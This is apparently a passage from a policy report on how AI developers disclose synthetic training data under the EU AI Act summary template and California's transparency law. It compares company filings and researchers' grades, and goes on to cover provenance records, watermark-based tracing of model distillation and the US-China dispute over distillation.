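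The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. According to a Spanish blog post, TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), there were more than thirty recipients, and the questions on copyright and transparency were aimed especially at companies that had not joined voluntary talks with the AI Office or published training summaries. If the blog is right, missing summaries are an early priority, though a request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law.

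### A worked example

An invented text model, Saffron 2, shows how the two laws treat different kinds of synthetic data. Its developer offers it in California and the EU. It trained the model on 2 trillion tokens of public web text, then on four smaller data sets:

- 300,000 instructions and responses, all written by its predecessor, Saffron 1, which is also on the market
- 100,000 pairs of responses from Saffron 1, ranked by paid annotators
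- 200,000 pairs of responses from Saffron 1, ranked by another company's model
- 800,000 reasoning examples from a free public data set, distilled from a third company's model and containing 4 billion tokens

| Data set | Section of the EU template | Basis for this placement | What California would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor's instructions and responses | 2.5, synthetic data | The template's text | "Yes" to item 12 |
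| Human-ranked pairs | 2.6, other sources | Interpretation. The responses may belong in 2.5. | The type of label, but not necessarily who wrote the responses |
| AI-ranked pairs | 2.5, synthetic data | The template's text for the rankings, interpretation for the responses | The type of label, but not that a model gave it |
| Public distilled set | 2.1, public data sets | The template's text | Probably its source, under item 1 |

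The human-ranked pairs are the hardest to place. Section 2.6 gives datasets "labelled by humans commissioned by the provider" as an example, so the developer could report "comparisons by paid annotators" there and add nothing else. That would describe the labels correctly, but readers wouldn't learn that Saffron 1 wrote all 200,000 responses. A good argument against this reading is that Section 2.6 covers only data that fit none of the earlier sections, and the responses are the output of another model.

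The training method also matters, because the template refers to training "directly" on another model's outputs, which describes DPO better than training through a reward model. The clearest filing would report the human labels in Section 2.6 and the responses in Section 2.5.

The template explicitly mentions AI feedback, which applies to the AI-ranked pairs. A complete answer to the form's question about which models generated the data would name both the judge and Saffron 1, because both contributed to this data set. A developer that thinks of the data only as AI feedback might name just the judge.

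The filing can contain very little about the public set. Section 2.5 directs providers to report public synthetic data sets in Section 2.1, where they must name a data set only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of the same type that they used. For Saffron 2, that threshold is about 60 billion tokens, and the distilled set has 4 billion, so a general description is enough. Under the template, that description "could include" whether the content is synthetic, but doesn't have to. The provider need not name the model that wrote all 800,000 examples anywhere in the filing. Other distilled sets could easily fall below the threshold too, since instruction-tuning data are usually tiny compared with pre-training data.

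Different rules would apply if a vendor had sold the same examples privately. A set made on the developer's behalf would go in Section 2.5, and the developer would have to identify the generator. A ready-made private set would go in Section 2.2.2, where the description "should indicate" the nature of the content, with synthetic data given as an example.

In California, a single "yes" to item 12 would cover the whole model, whether one of the four sets was synthetic or all of them were. Item 1 has no size threshold, so the developer may also have to identify the source of the public set, which the EU form leaves out. However, a high-level summary could just refer to "public datasets".

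Now suppose the developer drops the first and third sets. The remaining two contain a million responses, all written by models. The developer could still answer "no" to the first question in Section 2.5, because outsiders made the public set and, on the narrow reading, the human-ranked pairs count as human data. It might also try to answer "no" in California by arguing that it used data others had generated but did not itself use synthetic data generation. That argument looks weak if the developer sampled the candidate responses, although the reference to seed data in the law's definition of synthetic data gives it some support.

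### Disclosure and trade secrets

xAI argues that its choice of data gives it an advantage that competitors could copy from a detailed summary. Consumers, in its view, mostly care how well a model performs, so published test results help them more than lists of datasets. The European Commission accepts part of this concern. It deliberately left the exact mix of sources out of the template, along with the precise way providers select their data and train their models.

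Supporters of disclosure compare the summaries to food labels. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology note that California does not require developers to disclose the data themselves or any source code, and they count the use of synthetic data among the facts a developer can state without giving an opinion. Food labels, however, list ingredients in order of weight, while neither law clearly requires a developer to reveal whether synthetic data makes up a large part of the training data or very little of it.

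The public may also need this information for reasons other than choosing a product. A group of AI researchers told the Ninth Circuit that undisclosed data can contain personal information, illegal material and test questions, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). The Knight Institute argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that large technology companies control what people can find out about systems that increasingly shape online life. California denies that the law requires developers to disclose trade secrets, as MLex reported in *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). That position reduces the threat to xAI but makes it harder for the state to insist on detailed summaries.

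Disclosing that a model was trained on synthetic data tells competitors almost nothing, because the practice is so common. The name of the generator is more useful to them. Guha and colleagues found that test scores alone don't identify the best teacher model, so a competitor that learns which one a successful developer chose could avoid many experiments. Knowing the generator also helps outside researchers look for hidden biases in the data.

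A provider that broke another company's terms of use by training on its model's output would have to name that model in Section 2.5, and publishing this evidence could also cause legal trouble for the provider. Providers therefore have a reason to prefer the interpretations that keep a data set out of that section.

Developers have a weaker case for keeping the share of synthetic data secret. An exact breakdown could reveal a valuable training method, but a broad range, such as under 10%, 10% to 50% or over 50%, would give competitors little to copy. The EU template already uses broad ranges for the total size of the training data.

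## What have developers disclosed?

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Mistral AI have all confirmed in published EU summaries that they trained models on synthetic data. Five of the seven name at least one model that generated the data, and they name only their own models. None gives the total amount of synthetic data, and the EU form doesn't require it. Companies' published statements under California's law give even less information.

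### Generators in the EU summaries

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is one of the more specific filings. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as generators, but it introduces the list with "including", so there may be others. It also used specialised "internal and third-party models", which it doesn't name. The form requires developers to name any general-purpose model on the market, so either none of the third-party models fits that description or a name is missing, and readers can't tell which from the summary.

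A reader can learn little from the three names. Providers are supposed to link to the generators' own summaries where available, but OpenAI gives no links. GPT-5.6 also has at least three versions, Luna, Sol and Terra. *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026), a running list by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, includes a summary for Luna but none for the other two.

Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), for the small model Ministral 3 3B, names Mistral Small 3.1 and Mistral Medium 3 as sources of synthetic data. The company says it also used internal models and synthetic data sets from outside providers, but it does not identify the models that generated those sets. The document is dated 31 July 2025, but the year is probably a misprint for 2026, because the document gives a release date in December 2025 and researchers who looked for a summary from Mistral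 in January 2026 found none.

xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated 8 July, names only "Grok", which is what the company calls all its chat models. A second version, SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), appeared on 12 August under the company's new name and specifies Grok 4.3. The company was updating the document for a new model, Grok 4.6, and the AI Office had gained its enforcement powers ten days earlier. Either could explain the added detail. The new version also has a list of purposes that matches OpenAI's almost word for word, so readers learn little from it about either company's model.

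Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers at least eight models in the Gemini 3 Pro family and lists the generator of their synthetic data as the "Gemini 3 family of models", which is circular. Later models in the family could have been trained on the output of earlier ones, but Gemini 3 Pro came first and can't have been trained on the output of its own released version. The models that generated its synthetic data are either missing from the summary or among the internal models that Google says it "may" use.

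Anthropic and Meta do not name any of the models that generated their synthetic data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "speech to text models, large language models (LLM), and vision-language models (VLM)" in the field for model names. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark gives "a collection of generative AI models" in that field and "See above" in the next, which is for models not on the market.

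Microsoft reports in its *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) that all the model output it directly trained on came from internal models, mainly early versions of MAI-Thinking-1 that it calls MAI-Base-1.

| Company and model | Generators named | Purposes given | Amount | Preference data mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | Instruction following, reasoning, coding, safety and others | None | No |
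| Google, Gemini 3 Pro family | The Gemini 3 family | None | None | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | None | None | None | Yes |
| Meta, Muse Spark | None | Ideal responses, "golden" data sets, image captions | None | No |
| Microsoft, MAI-Thinking-1 | MAI-Base-1 | Mathematics, science, software, tool use, safety and others | No total, but all instruction-tuning responses | Reward models only |
| SpacexAI, Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | Grok 4.3 | Almost the same as OpenAI's | None | No |
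| Mistral AI, Ministral 3 3B | Mistral Small 3.1, Mistral Medium 3 | None | None | No |

All seven companies report more than 10 trillion tokens of text, but their training recipes are very different. Microsoft reports synthetic text only in post-training, while nearly half of K2-Horizon's pre-training corpus was synthetic.

The companies also define synthetic data differently. Meta counts captions for images, although the template treats them as enrichment. Anthropic counts the output of speech-to-text models, although people presumably spoke most of the words. Two companies that both answer "yes" may therefore mean different things.

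### Prompts, responses and labels

Of the seven filings, only Microsoft's indicates where the prompts, responses and labels came from. Some prompts came from people who used its Copilot assistant and had not opted out of training. For instruction tuning, Microsoft states that "all SFT [supervised fine-tuning] completions are model-generated". In reinforcement learning, the model being trained wrote the responses and a reward model scored them. Microsoft also used the Copilot conversations to train the reward models.

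However, Microsoft also had models write reasoning that it "appended to human-written responses". If it used those records for instruction tuning, "all" is too strong, because people wrote part of the responses. It may have used them at another stage, but this isn't clear from the filing.

Microsoft's disclosure has extra detail partly because it combines the EU form with California's list. For example, the Californian law, unlike the EU template, includes a question about why the developer needed synthetic data. Microsoft answered that human annotation could not supply enough material.

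According to ComplexDiscovery, Microsoft says that it excludes synthetic and AI-generated content from its training data, and its technical paper describes a pre-training corpus of human-generated data. These statements are consistent with the filing only if the exclusion is limited to pre-training. Without the filing, a reader might conclude that MAI-Thinking-1 was trained entirely on human-generated data.

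Developers disclose much less about preference data. Google lists "human-preference data" among its post-training data. Anthropic mentions "preference data used during reinforcement learning" but doesn't specify whether people or models supplied the preferences. Neither company identifies who wrote the responses being compared, or mentions preference data in its answers about synthetic data. OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Mistral don't mention preference data. This isn't evidence that they didn't use it, since OpenAI, for example, helped to establish training on such data.

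### The Californian statements

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in about 300 words. Its only sentence on synthetic data is "We also develop our systems using synthetic data," which answers the twelfth item on California's list without giving further detail. OpenAI named three models on the EU form.

Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) covers the twelve items in order. The company, which makes conversational assistants, uses synthetic data to fill gaps, improve safety and add abilities "like reasoning and tool use". It also describes some of its data sets as "generated using synthetic distilled data". The word "distilled" suggests that a stronger model acted as teacher. This is more than OpenAI discloses in California, though Inflection doesn't name the teacher model.

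Anthropic's statement also follows the list item by item. The law firm Goodwin (2026) compared it with OpenAI's and found it more structured, with more explanation, but neither company identifies a specific data set. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, reports that Anthropic's statement lists human preference data as one of four types of data. The statement gives the scale of the data as "billions of tokens", which Johnston considers a huge understatement. In its EU filing, Anthropic ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens, which supports Johnston's view.

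Meta has a general page on training data that covers the same topics as California's list, and its EU summary refers readers there for more on synthetic data. The page lists three uses for synthetic data: adding context such as labels, making up for scarce or unbalanced data, and helping to keep Meta's AI reliable, safe and efficient. It does not name the generators.

### How researchers have graded the summaries

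In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) turned the EU template into 242 checks, 28 of them for synthetic data and the "other sources" section. One evaluator gave each check 0, 0.5 or 1 point, weighted by importance, and a second evaluator verified the result. The checks for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score, and those for accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score.

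In January 2026 the researchers found no EU summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded four from smaller developers and a similar document for Phi-4 that Microsoft had not labelled as an EU summary.

| Model | Transparency, synthetic and other data | Usefulness, synthetic and other data | Transparency, whole document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 100% | Not applicable | 92.90% |
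| Bielik v3 11B | 100% | 100% | 88.02% |
| Bria 3.2 | 100% | Not applicable | 86.97% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 60% | 0% | 82.50% |
| Phi-4 | 8.89% | 0% | 33.30% |

A developer can score 100% without disclosing much, because the researchers ignored fields that didn't apply. One that answers "no" to synthetic data can get full marks by ticking a single box, which probably explains the two entries marked "not applicable". SmolLM3, which scored 60%, lost points because its developer, Hugging Face, left out the field for generators on the market and named them in the next field, for models not on the market. A reader might still learn more from that answer than from one that scored 100%.

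The evaluators also scored each summary's quality by comparing it with the template, without auditing the training data to check whether the summary was true. A developer that wrongly answered "no" could therefore score better than one that gave an honest but untidy "yes".

Summaries became much more common around the start of enforcement. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 7 August 2026) reported that most summaries got about a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. By early December the lab had found 80 summaries, graded 64 of them, and listed 46 models without one. Fifteen of the 64 got a B or better for transparency, none of them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft or xAI. In August the lab had found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax, but the December list also includes DeepSeek,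 Tencent and ByteDance.

The list of missing summaries is preliminary and probably too long. It includes "Gemini Flash 3.1 Lite", which appears to be the Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite named in Google's summary for the whole model family. The researchers dislike summaries that cover a family because its models may have been trained differently from one another.

The overall grades are a poor guide to disclosure about synthetic data. Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark both have a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. But in the section on synthetic and other data, the AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic 51% for transparency, while the Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) gives Meta 16%. Anthropic scored 31% for completeness in that section but full marks for consistency and correctness, perhaps because a short, general answer leaves little room for error. Meta scored 20% for both completeness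 and correctness, although, unlike Anthropic, it gave purposes for its synthetic data.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about building and releasing their models. In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, which Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) wrote for the index, gives Mistral 0 for disclosing how it acquires data and quotes the company as saying, "We do not communicate on our training datasets". CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives xAI 0 for what it discloses about training on user data.

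Both companies have since published EU summaries that briefly cover these topics, so the law has produced some information that they had not volunteered. IBM's case reflects less well on the EU process, or on IBM, because the company has the best record in one project but appears to lag in the other, where four of its Granite models are on the AI Accountability Lab's list of missing summaries.

### What outsiders can check in an open release

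OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training data, but outsiders can't verify this. The developers of Olmo 3 published its training data, so anyone can test many of their claims directly. For example, a reader can count the prompts from WildChat in the preference set for the reasoning models, search the prompts for benchmark questions, or confirm that every preferred response is attributed to the larger Qwen model.

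Outsiders can also measure things the developers did not report. For example, a researcher could draw 1,000 of the 200,000 preference pairs at random and pay people to compare the responses. If they preferred the smaller model's response in 200 pairs, the rate for the whole set would very likely be between 17.5% and 22.5%. The developers also named both Qwen models, so Melikidze and colleagues could test the same pairing on other prompts.

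The Swiss AI Initiative (2026) reports 17 trillion tokens of text for Apertus 1.5, although the form requires only a range. It describes the data as fully transparent and reproducible, and says it filtered the data to respect robots.txt, the file in which website owners tell crawlers what to avoid. A publisher that blocks crawlers can search open data for its own pages to check whether the filter worked. OpenAI also describes measures to respect robots.txt, but publishers can't search its training data.

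Even when a developer publishes its training data, an outsider can't easily prove that the published files are the ones it used without repeating the training and comparing the results. The data may also include text generated by a model whose own training data are not public. For example, anyone can read the responses that Qwen3 32B generated for Olmo 3, but Alibaba has not published Qwen3 32B's training data.

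Completing a disclosure form well is also different from releasing good data. Olmo 3 appears on neither of the AI Accountability Lab's lists, although its data allow closer inspection than almost any summary does. Still, developers often do both. Blankvoort and colleagues write in a Tech Policy Press article, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), that open-source developers are leading in transparency.

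### Are the filings too vague?

Critics first complained that summaries were missing. Open Future, a European think tank, pointed out in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released major models since the EU duty began in August 2025 without publishing a meaningful summary. OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions in the documents that accompany their models.

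The AI Accountability Lab complains that the summaries now available contain too little, and accuses most providers of trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations. It objects particularly to words such as "may" and "some", which leave readers unsure whether a company did something for a specific model. It finds the same problem in the answers on synthetic data. OpenAI, for example, writes that its specialised models "may be used" for coding examples.

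Johnston makes a similar case against Anthropic's California statement. He argues that it fails to meet the spirit of the law and some of its specific requirements, such as giving the dates when Anthropic first used its data sets. He also concludes from its style and a commercial detector's result that a model wrote it. He still thinks it may be the best statement of its kind, because those from OpenAI and xAI are shorter and equally vague.

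Developers can reply that the rules allow much of this. California requires only a "high-level summary", and PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) observes that the first filings follow that phrase closely. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission set the level of detail for each type of source partly to protect trade secrets. Mistral AI says it withholds its data sets to protect trade secrets and maintain the quality of its models. Trade secrets are also central to xAI's lawsuit against the Californian law, though Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law modest on its face.

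Timing is a weaker defence. Blankvoort and colleagues report that Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January 2026 that they were still working out the requirements. By then the template was about six months old and the duty already applied to new models, although enforcement had not begun. The threat of fines seems to have been more effective than the duty alone. Google's summary is dated about seven months after Gemini 3 Pro's launch, while OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) date from 29 and 30 July, just before enforcement began. In September, OpenAI completed its summary for GPT-6 Astra the day before the model reached the EU market.

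The EU template does not require companies to disclose what share of their training data is synthetic, so no company broke the rules by leaving that out. It does require the names of general-purpose models on the market that were used to generate the data, and "large language models" does not meet that requirement. It is also hard for a company to claim that the names of its own released models are trade secrets when OpenAI, xAI and Mistral have all named theirs.

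It is a more plausible reason for withholding the names of other companies' models. None of the seven filings names an outside generator, even though OpenAI used third-party models and Mistral used third-party synthetic data. So far, these summaries contain almost no information about distillation between companies.

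## Can the origin of synthetic data be recorded and traced?

A developer can record how it generated its own synthetic data, but it usually can't trace all the model-written text it trains on. Some of that text comes from web pages and other people's data sets, and the models that wrote it were often trained on model-written text themselves. Outsiders can sometimes detect that one model was trained on another's output, but the reliable tests require either a watermark or a copy of the text in question.

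### Model-written answers in a web crawl

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model behind R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 2025 *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the data came only from plain web pages and e-books, "without incorporating any synthetic data". But the company noticed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and it accepts that the base model may have learned from them.

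The two parts of the statement don't conflict, because DeepSeek did not generate these answers or add them deliberately. The amount of model-written text in the crawl is unknown, but even 0.1% of the tokens would be 14.8 billion, more than three times as many as in DeepSeek's later instruction-tuning set of about 800,000 examples.

DeepSeek also told the paper's referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The company has not published its training data, so outsiders can't check this or count the answers in the crawled pages.

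Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek credit for disclosing its sources of synthetic data but not for explaining how it acquired its data, partly because DeepSeek's statement doesn't separate pages the company crawled from existing public data sets. A developer can therefore document its synthetic data fairly well and still know little about its web text.

### Chains of generators and data sets

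Naming the model that generated synthetic data identifies only the last step in the data's history, which can include other models and people. To make the small set of first reasoning examples for R1, DeepSeek sampled several attempts at each problem from an earlier model, R1-Zero, and kept the correct and readable ones. DeepSeek-V3 then refined the reasoning and wrote clearer solutions. Human annotators also rewrote some examples in a more conversational style, a model imitated these, and people checked the results.

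A developer who trains a student on R1's output can truthfully name R1 as the generator. Tracing the text further back leads to R1-Zero and V3, then to V3-Base, and then to web pages containing answers from unspecified OpenAI models, whose training data are secret. The EU form is meant to make such chains traceable through links from one model's summary to the next, but they can't be traced this way past the first model without a summary.

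Public data sets form similar chains. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) started from 83 popular post-training data sets and used language models to search the documentation for their sources, then for the sources of those sources. People reviewed the links where the models' answers were uncertain. The search found 430 data sets and 971 links between them. Chains were longest in mathematics, where developers repeatedly rework the same few collections. *OpenDataArena* (2025) likewise reports that most new open data sets reuse existing ones and that data made from scratch are rare.

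These hidden connections can introduce duplicate examples and test problems. In one of the 83 data sets, 46% of the examples were exact duplicates because its developers had included overlapping sources. Another inherited 38% of the problems in Omni-Math, a mathematics test, from an earlier data set in the chain, although its developers had never added the test itself. The graph probably misses many links because the search could find only those that someone had written down. It also doesn't link data sets to the models that generated them.

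Licences become unclear in the same way. Suppose a data set combines questions from a forum that bans commercial use with answers from two companies' models, and its compiler releases everything under a permissive licence. Omitting the forum's restriction from the new licence doesn't remove it. Chang and Zhu (2026) point out in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* that a 2024 audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the sources of AI data sets, found that licences and derivation chains were often missing. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) adds that synthetic data may contain proprietary material from the generator's own training data, which no licence on the new data set would mention.

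### What would an adequate record contain?

Even careful developers lose information that they can't recover later. Chang and Zhu audited an internal collection of 113 synthetic recordings in which Japanese care workers hand over to the next shift. Every recording had a transcript, a note and a checklist of facts, so the collection was better documented than most data sets. Chang and Zhu still could not establish exactly how each recording was made. The pipeline had stored model names that always point to the provider's latest version, so the same name could refer to different models on different days. It had not stored the version of the speech software used for each recording, and one of the checking prompts had no version number.

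Gaps in the record of where synthetic data came from can't be filled by examining the finished text. Suppose a model writes a question about risotto from a forum post, then writes an identical question from a cookbook. If the pipeline didn't record the source when it ran, no one can later tell which question came from which source.

The table shows what a full record might contain for one example and one preference pair. The values are invented, and the generator is Saffron 1, the fictional model from the earlier example.

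| Field | Instruction-tuning example | Preference pair |
|---|---|---|
| Seed source | A forum post, with its address and date of collection | A user's question, with proof of consent |
| Prompt template | Template 4, plus the exact text sent to the model | The standing instructions for each response |
| Generator and version | Saffron 1, version of 3 March | A: version of 3 March. B: version of 10 May. |
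| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, eight samples | Temperature 1, one sample from each version |
| Filters | A program confirmed 750 g. Five samples failed. | A program confirmed that the responses differ |
| Judge | None | Model, version and prompt. A's chance of winning: 80% when first, 40% when second. |
| Human edits | An annotator cut a sentence. Both versions kept. | None |
| Licence and terms | The forum's licence and Saffron 1's terms on that date | The user agreement and the terms of the generator and judge |

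Chang and Zhu propose a similar minimum, plus the version of the generating code and the training runs that included the example. Some of the less obvious fields matter most, because they record facts that a finished data set containing only "A is better" would leave out. The five failed samples show that the question was hard for the generator, and the judge's two results show that the order of the responses strongly affected it.

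Recording the origin of synthetic data is difficult because every program in the pipeline has to save its part of the metadata as it runs. The metadata itself needs little storage. At 1,000 bytes per record, it would take up about 0.8 gigabytes for DeepSeek's instruction-tuning set.

DeepSeek's description of its own preference data explains the judging and filtering well but leaves unclear which models wrote the responses. The company used 66,000 pairs to train a reward model for helpfulness. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times in random order, and the company kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than 1. It also published the judging prompt and explained that the users' prompts came from public data sets or from people who had agreed to share them.

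### Standards for synthetic data

The best-known form of documentation is the datasheet, a set of questions that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed for describing a data set's contents, collection and intended uses. A datasheet describes the data set as a whole, so a reader could learn from it that two models generated the answers, but not which model wrote a particular answer.

MLCommons (2026), an industry and research consortium, added machine-readable provenance to version 1.1 of Croissant, its format for describing data sets. Developers can now attach a history to a whole data set, a file or an individual record. OASIS, a standards organisation, published a more general draft standard for tracking the origin, movement and quality of data, and asked for comments in *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026).

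The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has made some of this information compulsory. In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) warn that reviewers will see a flag on any new data set without the required metadata. NeurIPS's form for this metadata, the *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, includes a yes-or-no question about synthetic content. If the answer is yes, NeurIPS "strongly" encourages researchers to name the seed data, the generator and its version, and to explain how they checked the output. The form also has a place to record who or what carried out each step, including any human review of a model's labels.

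This is much closer to the table above than either California's or the EU's requirements, but it applies to researchers who publish their data, not to companies that keep it secret. Software also handles the new field inconsistently. A tool from MIT-LCP, a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes the synthetic-data answer under its own label. The standard Croissant software accepts files with this label but ignores the label itself, so a program that searches for synthetic data sets could miss a correctly completed form.

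### Watermarks that leave a trace in the student

Without records, investigators have to look for evidence in the model or its training text, which is easier if the text was watermarked. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a method in which a secret key and the preceding words determine which tokens in the vocabulary are "green". The generator then chooses green tokens slightly more often. After "risotto for", for example, "ten" might be green and "twelve" might not. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, ordinary text of 100 tokens should contain about 25 green tokens, and the chance of finding at least 50 is below one in a million.

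Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, tested whether a model trained on watermarked text keeps a trace of the watermark. They had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 watermarked instructions and answers, mixed these with unmarked ones in different proportions, and trained a Llama 1 model on each mixture.

Counting green tokens in the student's ordinary output does not work well, because the student favours green tokens only after word sequences from its training data, and most of its output contains other sequences. The researchers therefore ran new watermarked text through the student and checked, at each position, whether the token it predicted next was green. When they could not inspect the student's predictions, they sent it prompts from the generator and scored only the familiar sequences in its answers.

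The table gives the share of watermarked training data at which the test was convincing, meaning its p-value was below 0.00001. A student model that had never seen the watermarked text would produce such a result less than once in 100,000 tests.

| What the investigator has | Access to the student's predictions | Access to its answers only |
|---|---|---|
| The text that the generator supplied | 1% | 1% |
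| None of that text | 5% | About 10% |

A strict threshold matters when a company tests many models. If it tested 1,000 models that were not trained on watermarked text, it would expect 0.01 false positives at a threshold of 0.001%, but ten at 1%. These rates hold only if investigators count each word sequence once and ignore sequences already in the prompt. When Sander and colleagues skipped these precautions, the test flagged, with high confidence, student models that had not been trained on watermarked text.

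A negative result proves little, because several things weaken the trace. Training the student again on human-written text raised the typical p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. Making the green list depend on four preceding tokens instead of one almost removed the trace. Testing in the wrong language also made detection much harder. The researchers expect that rewording the watermarked text, a routine step in many pipelines, would also weaken the trace.

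A watermark in a model's output does not prove where the text came from. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) showed that a student model, trained on another model's watermarked output, can learn to produce watermarked text. Someone could use the student to write harmful text that appears to come from the original model's company. Further training on ordinary text also removes the learned watermark.

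Tracing synthetic data by watermark works only if the generator's owner added the watermark before anyone copied the output, so it can't help with the unmarked answers already in web crawls.

### Tracing text without a watermark

One test for unmarked text, called membership inference, checks whether a model predicts a passage unusually well. Sander and colleagues found that it could give very strong evidence that a model was trained on another model's output, but only when the investigator had the exact text and full access to the trained model's predictions. A company that suspects a competitor's closed model was trained on its output usually lacks full access to that model's predictions, and it also lacks the exact text if the competitor used hidden accounts.

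Similarity between two models' answers is easier to measure but harder to interpret. If a model writes like ChatGPT, its developers may have deliberately trained it on ChatGPT's output, or that output may have come from a public data set or from web pages like those in DeepSeek's crawl. Comparing style can't show which explanation is correct.

Developers who use detectors of AI-written text to clean a web crawl can't tell how far to trust the flags, because they don't know what share of the pages models wrote. Suppose a detector catches 90% of model-written pages and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. In a crawl of a million pages, 5% of them model-written, it would flag 45,000 of the model-written pages, miss the other 5,000, and wrongly flag 9,500 human-written ones. If models wrote only 1% of the pages, more than half of the flagged pages would be human-written. Even a correct flag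 doesn't identify which model wrote the page.

Companies that sell access to their models can also look for evidence in their own records of who asked for what. In February 2026, according to Lawfare, Anthropic reported that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, while Google described an attack with 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a programmer who uses the model heavily. A company can use such records to show that someone collected the output, but not that the output ended up in a training set.

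### Terms of use and the distillation dispute

These limits matter because companies forbid some uses of their models' output. When Taori and colleagues built Alpaca, OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to train competing models. A company that opens an account accepts such terms, but someone who later downloads a public data set of the answers may never have seen them. Sander and colleagues also ask whether a student model counts as a derivative work of its teacher model. A developer with incomplete records may not know that these issues affect its model.

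The dispute became diplomatic in 2026. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based groups of using proxy accounts to copy American models in "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on distillation, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly concealed their access through resellers and "transfer stations", which relay requests from users the American companies block.

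The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to the scale, the concealment and the breach of terms. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. But those models came out in August and September 2025, after DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The original versions of V3 and R1 can't have learned from the newer models, so the agencies may mean later updates. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open model that anyone can download, so not every item on it is evidence of a breach.

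The accusation also conflicts with DeepSeek's statement to the referees about OpenAI's reasoning examples, if the agencies mean the original R1. Publishing the training data could help settle the dispute, although the agencies could still argue that DeepSeek had left some of it out.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry said that they lack a legal basis and that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, according to the state-run *Global Times* (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies. The ministry is right that distillation is common practice, but that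 doesn't answer the charge of using false accounts.

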